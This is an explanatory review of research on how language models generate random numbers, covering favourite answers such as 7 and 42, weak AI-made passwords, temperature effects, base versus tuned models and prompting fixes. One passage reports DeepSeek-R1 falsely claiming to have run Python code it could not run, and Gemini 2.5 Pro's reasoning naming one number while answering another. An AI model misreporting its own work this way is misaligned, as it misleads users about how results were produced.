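Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, sent 75,600 separate requests to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 and a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Each request asked for a random number between 1 and 5, 1 and 10 or 1 and 100, and no other text. He wrote the requests in seven languages and used six temperatures from 0.1 to 2, with 100 requests for every combination.

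| Range | Most common answers | Some exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3, then 4 | Gemini 2.0 mostly answered 1 in Japanese |
| 1 to 10 | 7 | DeepSeek-R1 favoured 5 in Chinese; Llama 3.1 favoured 8 in Chinese and Russian |
| 1 to 100 | 37, 42, 47 and 73 | The favourites varied between models |

When asked for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 7 in about 80 percent of all calls. If 80 of 100 answers are 7 instead of the expected 10, the excess of 7s alone adds 490 to the chi-square value, for which the usual threshold is 16.9. The models also avoided the ends of each range. For numbers from 1 to 100, only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 gave any answers below 20 or above 90, and only rarely. Most models gave numbers above 50 more often than lower ones.

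Coronado-Blázquez repeated one test with 1,000 calls, in case 100 calls were too few to show which of the 100 possible numbers a model never uses. At a temperature of 0.8, GPT-4o-mini gave eight different numbers in 100 calls and only two more in the longer run. A fair draw would produce about 63 different numbers in 100 calls and almost certainly all 100 in 1,000.

One model in the next section answers 42 in 78 percent of calls. Two separate calls both give 42 about 61 percent of the time (0.78 × 0.78), so at least that share of answer pairs match, compared with 1 percent for uniform draws from 1 to 100. The model's total variation distance from uniform is at least 0.77, because 42 has a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.01.

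The same problem affects passwords. *Vibe Password Generation*, a 2026 report by the security company Irregular, found that the GPT, Claude and Gemini models it tested all produced weak passwords. According to VPN Central's *LLM-Generated Passwords Show Predictability, Repetition, and Low Entropy Flaws*, 50 requests to Claude Opus 4.6 gave only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password* explains that the requests were made in separate sessions, so the model couldn't have copied an earlier answer.

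Two truly random 16-character passwords would practically never match. If the 50 requests were typical, an attacker who first tried the password Claude produced most often would be right 36 percent of the time. Irregular also warns that coding agents (models that write and run software) can put such passwords into a program without the developer noticing.

### Temperature, wording and the order of the options

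Raising the temperature, which should make a model's answers more varied, often made little difference in Coronado-Blázquez's tests. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 to all 100 requests in English for a number from 1 to 10, but to only 34 of 100 in Japanese. He left the settings that discard unlikely tokens at their defaults, so the software may have removed most of the alternatives before picking one.

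Gu, De and colleagues (2026), mainly at Google DeepMind, also varied these settings one at a time in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and no setting produced answers that passed a test for a uniform or a normal distribution. At temperatures up to 10, the answers still failed, and the models often didn't give a number in the required format.

Larger models also failed. Gu and colleagues made 1,024 separate requests for a digit from 0 to 9, for a number between 0 and 1, and for a number from a normal distribution. For all three, the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro were too far from the target distribution to be plausibly explained by chance. When Qwen3-8B had to answer without reasoning first, it gave 42 every time they asked for a number from 1 to 100.

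With more than a thousand answers, even a modest bias can give a tiny p-value, so these results alone don't show how large the bias is. In another experiment, which gives a better idea of its size, Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security guard who picks one of four servers, A to D, to inspect. The instructions said to choose each server with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70 percent of the time, B 30 percent, A 0.2 percent and D 0.1 percent.

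An attacker who had noticed this would attack D and succeed 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if the inspections were even. The success rate was the same for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 96.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Some of these preferences depend on where an option appears, not what it is. When the options were "left, right, up, down, fire", the answers favoured "up". When Gu and colleagues changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the answers favoured "left" and "right". A model may therefore favour different options in different tests, even when the tests offer the same ones.

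### Matching a stated distribution

The tasks in *UnpredictaBench* are more varied. In one, the model has to give a number from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18. In others, it has to give a possible output of a short computer program, or three words in random order. Abaskohi and colleagues sent each task to a model in 100 independent requests, with reasoning switched off in the main test. The score, KS@100, is the share of the 448 tasks on which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't reject the model's 100 answers. An ordinary random number generator scores 100 percent.

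The rejection threshold of 0.0001 makes the test very lenient. With 100 answers, it rejects a model only if the cumulative share of its answers is more than about 22 percentage points from the true share somewhere in the range. The usual 5 percent threshold would allow a gap of only about 14 points. A model asked to draw whole numbers from 1 to 100 could leave out every number below 16 and above 85 and still usually pass. A model asked to flip a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time could answer "heads" every time and pass, because the gap would be only 20 points.

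Even so, the models passed few tasks. The table also shows the scores when Abaskohi and colleagues tested only 2 or 20 answers per task.

| Model | 2 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 94.9% | 77.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 87.0% | 58.6% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8% | 33.8% | 4.7% |

Nvidia's Nemotron scored highest of the models tested. GPT-5.4 passed about 68 of the 448 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 21. Qwen3.5-2B, which is far smaller at two billion parameters, passed about 79.

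A pair of answers fails the test only if both are extreme, so scores for pairs mostly measure whether a model gives believable values. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Qwen3.5-2B with two answers but worse with 100. Their individual answers are usually plausible, but as a group they don't vary as real draws would. A researcher who checked only a few answers could easily miss this.

The difference was greatest when the task was to put a short list in random order. The score for these tasks depends only on which item comes first, so a model that always starts with the same item fails. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of them, while Qwen3.5-2B passed 37 percent.

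Models also failed by getting the distribution wrong. On one Poisson task, OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model, gave mostly numbers near zero, although the true distribution extended beyond 20. Temperature mattered more here than in Coronado-Blázquez's tests. Nemotron passed 5 percent of the text and code tasks at a temperature of 0.1, 34 percent at 1 and 40 percent at 1.2. But higher temperatures also led OLMo-3 to give more answers far outside the target distribution.

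### Whether reasoning helps

Abaskohi and colleagues tested whether four models gave better answers when they wrote out a chain of reasoning first. They didn't test this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3.5-2B. On the text and code tasks, KS@100 rose by 3.5 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 2.3 for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for Nemotron. It didn't change for Qwen3.5-35B. That model mentioned a much wider range of numbers in its reasoning than in its answers, because its reasoning kept ending on the same number.

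They allowed at most 4,096 tokens per answer, so longer reasoning might have helped more. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro always reason before they answer, and both failed Gu and colleagues' tests of separate requests.

The reasoning can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes went through about 40 numbers before giving one from 1 to 100, and its answer often differed from the number chosen in its reasoning. In more than 60 percent of calls, it proposed generating the number with a Python function. It could not run code, but Coronado-Blázquez found many cases where it falsely reported having done so and gave a result.

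Gu and colleagues give a similar example from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also had no tools in that test. According to a summary of its reasoning, its random number generator had produced a 3, but the model then answered 8. A model's description of a random method is therefore no evidence that it used one.

### A stricter test

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard distributions. They made 1,000 independent requests for each distribution and counted a p-value below 0.01 as a failure. For the 12 continuous distributions, a gap of about 7 percentage points in the cumulative shares was enough to fail, about a third of the gap *UnpredictaBench* allows. The two sets of pass rates therefore can't be compared directly.

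Ten of the 11 models failed on all 15 distributions. The other passed only the simplest task, which was to answer 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Seven models were about 30 percentage points off on this task, as they would be if they answered 1 every time.

The failures also occurred in tasks where the random number was only part of the answer. Zhao and colleagues asked each of six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per request, and to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put 46.8 percent of the correct answers at B and 5.5 percent at D. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B put more than half at C.

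In another task, each model wrote 1,000 descriptions of people whose heights should have followed a normal distribution with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average heights were only 2 to 4 cm too high, but the standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. GPT-4o's was 3 cm. In a normal distribution with that spread, only about one person in 20 would differ from the average by more than 6 cm, compared with more than half at the intended spread.

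An invented dataset can have a plausible average and still have far too little variation. The psychology researchers who fabricated response times for Hartgerink made a related mistake. Their standard deviations were too similar from one imaginary participant to the next.

### Many numbers in one response

The 11 models did somewhat better when Zhao and colleagues asked for all 1,000 numbers in one response. The median model passed one of the 15 distributions (7 percent), and the best passed six.

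The study also measured how far the numbers would have to move, on average, to match the true distribution. For uniform numbers between 0 and 1, a perfect match would score 0, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. No model scored below about 0.15 when asked for one number per request, but the best list scored 0.01.

Shorter lists can help too. When Abaskohi and colleagues asked for 10 values at a time and combined the lists to get 100 values, Nemotron's score on the text and code tasks rose from 35 to 52 percent, and OLMo-3's from 6 to 24 percent. But the smallest model they tested this way, Llama-3.2-1B, did slightly worse.

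Lists have an advantage because earlier numbers can affect later ones. If the digit 3 hasn't appeared for a while, the model may give it a higher probability, which evens out the totals. But this means the numbers aren't independent draws. The tests in both studies ignore the order of the numbers, so a list can pass them without being random.

In one experiment on order, Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for one digit at a time and included all its previous answers in each new request. The digits were close to uniform overall, but the model tended to choose digits far from recent ones. They measured this with autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the value a fixed number of places later. In a random list, it should be close to zero at every distance, but here it was slightly negative for distances of up to about ten places.

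When each request included only the last answer, the digits were far from uniform. The model mostly switched between 7 and the low digits 1 and 2. This suggests that one previous answer was enough to move the model away from that answer, but that it needed the whole list to use the digits about equally often.

Gu and colleagues also asked for 1,024 values in a single response. The models often gave the wrong number of values. The digits were sometimes close to uniform, but in one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a pattern that repeated every ten values, much like the repeated 0123456789 in the first section.

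When models generated many lists, the first and second values didn't follow the requested distribution, and lists of normally distributed numbers always started within a very narrow range. This would be expected if models balance their totals, because the first number has no earlier numbers to offset. Someone who collected numbers from many short lists could therefore get the same bias as with separate requests.

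Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 write lists of 50 to 2,000 values. As the lists got longer, their distance from the true distribution fell at first, then rose steadily past about 1,000 values. Because the distance itself rose, the fact that bias is easier to detect in longer lists can't explain this result.

Lists were also much less reliable for other distributions than for uniform digits. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, neither including the previous answers nor asking for a full list gave good samples from a normal distribution. Many measurements, such as height and weight, roughly follow a normal distribution, so this weakness matters more for invented data than an uneven choice of digits does.

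### Lists by people and by models

Some of the earlier research compared models directly with people. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, compared 10,000 lists of random digits from ChatGPT-3.5, averaging about 300 digits each, with lists from 37 people in a 2008 study. The table shows how often each kind of step from one digit to the next occurred.

| Next digit | Random digits | People | ChatGPT-3.5 |
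|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| One higher | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| One lower | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

Both people and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the same digit twice in a row too rarely, but the model's bias was much stronger. A list of 300 random digits should contain about 30 such repeats. At the observed rates, a person would write about 23 and ChatGPT-3.5 would usually write none. A list of only 50 digits could be enough to reveal the model's bias. Fewer than 1 percent of random lists that long have no repeats, compared with about 95 percent of lists written at ChatGPT-3.5's rate.

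People also counted up or down by one too often, while ChatGPT-3.5 did so too rarely. Harrison nevertheless describes the model's lists as more random overall. Across all the lists, the model used the digits very evenly, each between 9.9 and 10.3 percent of the time, but these totals don't show whether each list was equally even.

The comparison isn't exact, because the people could stop whenever they liked while the model had a target length. ChatGPT-3.5 is also an old model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's tendency to jump away from recent digits suggests that newer models have a similar bias, but Gu and colleagues used a different measure, so it isn't clear whether the bias has weakened.

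Another early study, Van Koevering and Kleinberg's *How random is random?* (2024), tested several models on coin flips. Coronado-Blázquez reports that some of them departed markedly from chance. Abaskohi and colleagues cite *How random is random?* as evidence that models have human-like biases. The results for digits only partly support this, because the model avoided repeats as people do but did not share their habit of counting up or down.

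### The same answer again and again

A person asked for a number a hundred times will remember the earlier answers, so the closest human comparison to separate requests to a model is a crowd in which each person answers once. In the pooled studies described earlier, 28.4 percent of people chose 7 when they named a single digit, so two people picked at random would both have said 7 about 8 percent of the time. For a model that answers 7 in 80 percent of calls, the chance that two calls both return 7 is 64 percent.

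This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a crowd includes people with different favourites, while a hundred calls all go to the same system. Using several models could add a limited amount of variety. All six models Coronado-Blázquez tested chose 7 most often overall from 1 to 10, although a few chose another number in particular languages.

The signs of fabrication in data invented with a model would therefore depend on how the fabricator asked for the numbers. If someone gets 200 random digits through separate requests and 80 percent of the answers are 7, counting how often each digit appears will expose the fabrication. If they ask for all 200 in one list and get digits like ChatGPT-3.5's, the counts will probably look normal, but the list will have almost no consecutive repeats. A random list would have about 20, with a standard deviation of 4.

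Tests based on human habits could also check for the wrong pattern. Beber and Scacco, for example, look for too many pairs of neighbouring digits, such as 12. If ChatGPT-3.5's biases carried over to the last two digits of longer numbers, those numbers would contain too few such pairs. An examiner would detect this only with a test that flags too few pairs as well as too many.

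## Why language models favour certain numbers

Language models share some human habits, such as choosing 7 and avoiding repeats, and the common explanation is that they copy these habits from the human-written text they learn from. If copying were the whole explanation, models would have these habits as soon as they had learned to predict text, and their answers would vary as much as a crowd's. But several chat models answer 7 in about 80 percent of calls, compared with 28.4 percent of people in the pooled studies.

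One way to test the explanation is to compare base models, which have learned only to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Ansari made this comparison by calculating the probability of every whole number in a range from the model's token probabilities, instead of collecting answers. Most models use different tokens for "17" with and without a space in front, so the calculation adds the probabilities of both forms. Each number's probability is then divided by the total for all valid numbers to give the model's distribution over them.

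This method has no sampling error, so chance can't make a model look more biased than it is. As a check, Ansari collected 5,000 responses from one small model. Its most common number made up 58.7 percent of the valid answers, close to the computed 57.9 percent.

The comparison covers 15 pairs of base and tuned models with at most about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In every pair, the tuned model's choices of a number from 1 to 30 were further from uniform than the base model's. The table gives the total variation distances for six of the pairs.

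| Model | Base distance | Tuned distance | Base favourite | Tuned favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The largest possible distance for this range is 0.967, so the tuned Gemma is about as far from uniform as a model can be. It answers 17 with 99.96 percent probability, although its base version gave 17 a probability slightly below the uniform one in 30. Eight of the 15 pairs are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so agreement among the 15 is weaker evidence than it would be if the pairs were unrelated.

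Tuning doesn't shift every model toward the same number. The probability of 17 rose with tuning in ten pairs of base and tuned models and fell in five. Qwen3-1.7B's base version gave 17 more than five times the probability it would have if all numbers were equally likely, but the tuned version almost never chooses it. Ansari tested each tuned model with two prompt formats, which gave 33 usable results for each range, and each base model with one, which gave 16.

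| Range | Most common favourite, tuned | Most common favourite, base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 (30 of 33) | 3 (13 of 16) |
| 1 to 10 | 7 (28 of 33) | 7 (11 of 16) |
| 1 to 20 | 14 (12 of 33) | 15 (5 of 16) |
| 1 to 30 | 17 (14 of 33) | 17 (6 of 16) |
| 1 to 100 | 42 (13 of 33) | 50 (4 of 16) |

Most base models already have a mild preference for 7, which supports the copying explanation. The human answers were at least 0.18 from uniform, since 7 alone exceeded its fair share by 18 percentage points. For numbers from 1 to 10, the median distance from uniform was 0.19 for base models and 0.74 for tuned ones. Copying could therefore explain the size of the bias in base models, but not the much larger bias in tuned models.

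### Endpoints, round numbers and repeats

Base models already avoid the ends of the range. They typically gave the lowest and highest numbers 30 to 60 percent of the probability of an average number in between, depending on the range. In tuned models the figure was below 0.1 percent. Kubovy and Psotka thought that people rule out the endpoints too, so models could also have first copied this habit from people.

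Language models avoid round numbers only after tuning. For numbers from 1 to 100, leaving out 100 itself, the typical base model chose multiples of ten 92 percent as often as a uniform random draw would, and the typical tuned model almost never chose them. Other multiples of five fell from 110 percent of the uniform rate to 16 percent.

Ansari notes that Kubovy and Psotka's account doesn't include the tendency to avoid multiples of ten. However, this tendency resembles human behaviour, since the six least popular numbers in Veritasium's survey of 200,000 people were all multiples of ten. If it came from people, models probably acquired it during tuning, because the base models don't show it.

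Two other comparisons with people gave weaker results. Tuned models clearly preferred odd numbers only in the range from 1 to 100, where 27 of the 33 results showed this preference, and base models already had a slight preference for them. Kubovy and Psotka also suggested that people may reject the middle of a range, but the models hardly did so.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They collected 1,500 answers from each model to a request for a random number from 0 to 10. The base models' most common answer was 7, but the tuned models gave it far more often. On a chi-square measure, the tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base models. The 70-billion-parameter models were all less uniform than the smaller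 ones.

They also asked for lists of ten numbers from the same range. If a repeat is any number that already appeared in the list, random lists most often have three repeats, and so did the base models' lists. Every tuned model's lists most often had none, which happens in only about 0.15 percent of random lists.

This is a problem for the simplest copying explanation. People avoid repeats, so a model that had learned the habit from their writing should show it before tuning. After tuning, a test that only counts digits can miss the bias. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned models used the numbers more evenly across all their lists than the base model did.

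### Favourites in larger models

Developers rarely release the base versions of the largest chat models, so most evidence about those models comes only from the finished chat versions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a uniform random number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. It answered 42 in 78 percent of the calls and gave only 15 different numbers, whereas 200 fair draws would give about 87.

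When told not to pick 42, the model answered 37 in 52 percent of calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent of calls, and 3 in 71 percent when 7 was excluded. An unusual preference for one number can't explain the bias, because the model also strongly favours a second number when the first is excluded.

Gemini 3 Flash also favoured 42, in 91 percent of calls, but the four other models that Jang and colleagues tested had different favourites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89 percent of calls. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its favourite, 73, made up only 11 percent of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2's favourite was 1, at 33 percent, so not all tuned models avoid the endpoints.

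### Which stage of training makes the difference

Jang and colleagues examined the stages of training separately for some smaller models. They gave each model five tasks with a stated distribution, such as a fair coin, an equal choice among five numbers or a choice between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. The table shows the average distance between the answers and the stated distributions.

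| Model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 0.236 |
| After training on example responses | 0.321 |
| After training on which of two responses is better | 0.411 |
| After rewards for answers that a program can check | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5 after more text prediction, including code | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 after instruction tuning | 0.540 |

The error rose at every stage of OLMo-2's tuning. Each stage built on the one before, so the comparison doesn't show what any stage would have done alone. Further training doesn't always make a model worse at this, since Qwen2.5-Coder processed trillions more tokens than the base model without becoming less random.

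All these comparisons have a weakness. Base models need a few worked examples before they reliably answer a request, while tuned models receive it in a chat format, so the difference in prompts might cause some of the difference in answers. (West and Potts used no examples with either kind, and their results went in the same direction.)

Jang and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the change tuning had made, then added different amounts of that change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average distance was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.29 with half of it, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125 percent. For the first stage of OLMo-2's tuning, it rose from 0.24 to 0.32 with the full change and 0.41 with 125 percent.

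This is the best evidence that tuning itself causes the loss of randomness, because nothing else differed between the tests. It doesn't show which part of the tuning is responsible. The 0.46 for the fully tuned Qwen is lower than the 0.54 in the table, which suggests that the chat format accounted for some of the original gap.

Tuning doesn't make every answer worse. On the 70–30 task, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was closer to the target than its base version. Base models are also unreliable, and all three in the main comparison missed both uneven five-way distributions by a wide margin. These experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of tuning's effect in the largest chat models is unknown.

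### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A model can often describe a distribution that it can't draw from. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts with GPT-4o on the same five tasks. Eight asked for one answer per call, some with reasoning or a warning about the bias, and the average distance from the target distribution was between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two asked for a list of 20 values or for the probabilities, and the distance was only 0.03.

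In a separate test, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70 percent and B with 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The stated probabilities affected the answer, but the model always gave the likelier option, which would be the best strategy for guessing the outcome.

One prompt told the model to make the draw in steps, first picking a number between 0 and 1, then answering with the first option if the number was below 0.7. This method only works if the number is random. The model's numbers were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose the first option every time.

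The lists of 20 values weren't random either. They contained each value about as often as the target required, but in nearly the same order on every call. The coin-flip lists switched between heads and tails at about three-quarters of the steps, more than the 60 percent typical of people. The model seems to construct a suitable list and then repeat it. A description works for the same reason, since the model can repeat one correct answer on every call.

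In these five tasks, the prompt stated the distribution, so describing it required little more than repeating the prompt. Jang and colleagues' survey experiment is a better test of what the model has learned. They had GPT-4o answer each of 100 Pew Research Center survey questions as 100 different people, defined by traits such as age, education and party. The distance between the combined answers and the real results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o for the overall distribution of answers.

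The descriptions were therefore much better but still far from exact. In a smaller test, 57 percent of the pairs of imaginary person and question produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Each imaginary person stood for everyone with the same six traits, and real people who share those traits disagree, so the answers should have varied, even though a single real person might be that consistent.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't repair the bias

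A model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. Temperature divides these scores before the conversion. If the logits of two tokens differ by g, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is

p₁/p₂ = exp(g/T)

On the 70–30 task, Jang and colleagues found a gap of 14.75 between GPT-4o's top two answers. At a temperature of 1, the first answer is about 2.5 million times as likely as the second. At 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows, it is still about 1,600 times as likely. Producing the correct ratio of 7 to 3 would require a temperature of about 17, at which the gap divided by the temperature is 0.85.

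No single temperature would work for every task. The same calculation gives these results for the four distributions whose gaps they measured:

| Stated probabilities (%) | Measured gap | Correct gap | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 14.75 | 0.85 | 17 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 3.75 | 0.51 | 7 |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | over 16 | 0.29 | over 55 |
| 50, 50 | 9.21 | 0 | None is high enough |

The last row applies to any task with equal probabilities. Raising the temperature brings two unequal probabilities closer together but never makes them equal or reverses their order.

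A high temperature also makes irrelevant tokens more likely. Suppose a meaningless token has a logit 20 below the top answer's. At a temperature of 1, it is about 500 million times less likely than that answer, but at a temperature of 17 it is only about three times less likely. A vocabulary contains many thousands of such tokens, so the model would mostly write nonsense. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that models often failed to give a properly formatted number at temperatures up to 10.

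These gaps come from prompts that stated uneven or restricted distributions, and they are much larger than the gap behind GPT-4o's preference for 42. At a higher temperature, the model would pick 42 less often from 1 to 100, but 42 would still be its most common choice.

The models' probabilities were already concentrated before the software discarded any unlikely tokens, so the discarding rule isn't the main cause either. Ansari found that a common version of the rule added a median of only 0.035 to the distance from a uniform distribution at a temperature of 1.

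### How common numbers are in text

Models might favour certain numbers because those numbers are common in their training text. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) counted digits in the 22-terabyte text collection used to train OLMo-2 and found that small digits were the most common, roughly as Benford's law predicts. It then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits instead of 10 percent. When Mistral-7B made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

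Shao and colleagues also measured how strongly individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, favoured each digit. The neurons' combined preferences had a correlation of 0.949 with the digits' frequencies in the text. Switching off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most favoured 1 made that digit less common in the answers of all four models they tested. These neurons therefore help to produce the extra 1s, but Shao and colleagues say that proving the text caused the neurons' preferences would require changing the training data.

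Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, controlled the training data by training a small model from scratch on numbers from zero to two million, written in words and drawn with equal probability. The model learned the even distribution well, except that it gave too much probability to numbers such as "one", which also occur inside longer numbers such as "one hundred and nine". The data contained no human choices, so a model can develop favourite numbers without copying people's preferences.

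But models' random choices do not match the overall frequency of numbers. Based on frequency, they should favour 1, but they usually avoid it, even before tuning. Coronado-Blázquez also found that most chat models choose numbers above 50 more often than lower ones.

Models may favour the numbers that follow requests for a random one in their training text. For instance, 42 is a famous joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and programmers often use it to start a random number generator in example code. Shao and colleagues counted digits in general, so their results can't show whether these uses made 42 a favourite. Counting the numbers that appear near words such as "random" would test the copying explanation more directly.

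### How models split numbers into tokens

Some models write a number such as 17 as one token, while others write it as a 1 followed by a 7. This could affect their preferences, because a model that writes one digit at a time has to choose the first digit before the second. But a base model and its tuned version normally split numbers the same way, so tokenisation alone can't explain why tuning changes the probabilities. Ansari's pairs also include both kinds of model, and the probabilities became less uniform after tuning in every pair.

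Tokenisation could still explain some preferences in base models, but its effect is hard to separate from that of frequency, because common strings are more likely to get their own token. Ranga and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which models favoured heads over tails. The word "heads" was a single token, unlike "tails", but it was also more common in the training data.

*The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) offers indirect evidence that tokenisation isn't the main reason for uneven probabilities. It measured how unevenly a Qwen model spread its probability over its whole vocabulary in five languages. The model uses the same set of tokens for English and Polish, but its probabilities were more concentrated in Polish. The experiment used ordinary text, not number choices, so it does little to explain why a model prefers 42.

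### Training towards one best answer

Tuning might make models less random because it rewards good answers one at a time. If the model gives number n with probability P(n) and earns a reward r(n), its average reward is

Σ P(n) r(n)

When every number earns the same reward, a model's average reward doesn't depend on how varied its answers are. If one number earns even slightly more than the others, the average is highest when the model always gives that number. Developers usually limit how far reward-based training can move a model from its starting point, but the reward itself doesn't encourage variety. Jang and colleagues suggest that such rewards select for repetition.

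This would explain why tuned models are so predictable but have different favourites, since a small initial advantage could determine which number a model favours. But it can't be the whole cause, because about two-fifths of the increase in OLMo-2's error came from the first stage of tuning, which used example responses and no rewards. The last stage, which rewarded correct answers, added the least. Mistral-7B was tuned only on examples, according to its public description, and its average distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

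Example responses could have a similar effect if they contain too few different answers to the same kind of request, or if most requests have one correct answer. They could also pass on human habits such as avoiding round numbers, which Ansari considers plausible but didn't test because the tuning data for the models in that study isn't public. But Jang and colleagues describe OLMo-2's full training pipeline as released, so researchers may be able to check which numbers its example responses contain, then repeat the tuning without them to see whether the same preferences appear.

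## How a language model can produce unbiased numbers

Most of the tests described so far measured a model's unaided answers. Abaskohi and colleagues, for example, told models to answer "without explanation or code". A person who can't make up random digits can still roll a ten-sided die, and a model may also do better with help. Researchers have tried giving models a method to follow, a random number to start from, extra training, or a program to run.

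### Turning a string of characters into a number

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) of Sakana AI propose a prompt that tells the model to write a random-looking string of characters and then calculate its answer from the string. The randomness still comes from the software's draw of each token, but a string takes many draws, while a direct answer may take only one.

The prompt leaves the choice of calculation to the model. When the options were equally likely, DeepSeek-R1 usually added up the characters' standard numerical codes, divided the sum by the number of options and took the remainder. For example, the codes for the characters in "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing 243 by 10 leaves a remainder of 3, so a model asked for a digit would answer 3.

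The remainder is less biased than the characters. Suppose a model picks each character independently, with a 60 percent chance of an even code. The sum of two codes is even if both are even (36 percent) or both are odd (16 percent), so it is even 52 percent of the time. With three characters, the sum is even 50.4 percent of the time. Each extra character cuts the bias to a fifth.

For any number of outcomes M, Misaki and Akiba prove a limit on the total variation distance from uniform. If the string has n independent characters, and the remainder of each character's code is at distance d from uniform, then

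TV ≤ ½ √(M − 1) × (2d)ⁿ

For ten outcomes and 16 characters at a distance of 0.3, the limit is ½ × 3 × 0.6¹⁶, or about 0.0004. This formula is for a prime number of outcomes, but the general theorem gives the same result for ten. The limit applies to the model's probabilities, and a sample of answers would still vary by chance.

The formula is useful only if d is below 0.5. A model that used only characters with even codes would have a d of at least 0.5, and its sum would be even no matter how long the string was.

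The proof also assumes that the characters are independent, which can't be exactly true because a model generates each character based on the earlier ones. Misaki and Akiba checked 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the remainders of characters up to three places apart were almost independent, with a distance of at most 0.065 between the observed pairs and independent ones. This check could miss patterns that involve more than two characters. They also prove a result that allows characters to depend on earlier ones, but it requires a more complicated calculation than adding up codes.

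The table shows how well the method worked on two tasks. One was to choose between heads and tails with probabilities of 30 and 70 percent. The other was to choose among nine options, one with a probability of 36 percent and the rest with 8 percent each. The figures are average distances between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies in sets of 100 answers.

| Model | Two options, ordinary prompt | Two options, string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, string |
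|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Random number generator | – | 0.040 | – | 0.128 |

A model that always chose the most likely option would score 0.30 on the first task and 0.64 on the second, so GPT-4o almost always chose that option with the ordinary prompt. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, matched the stated probabilities about as closely as a random number generator did.

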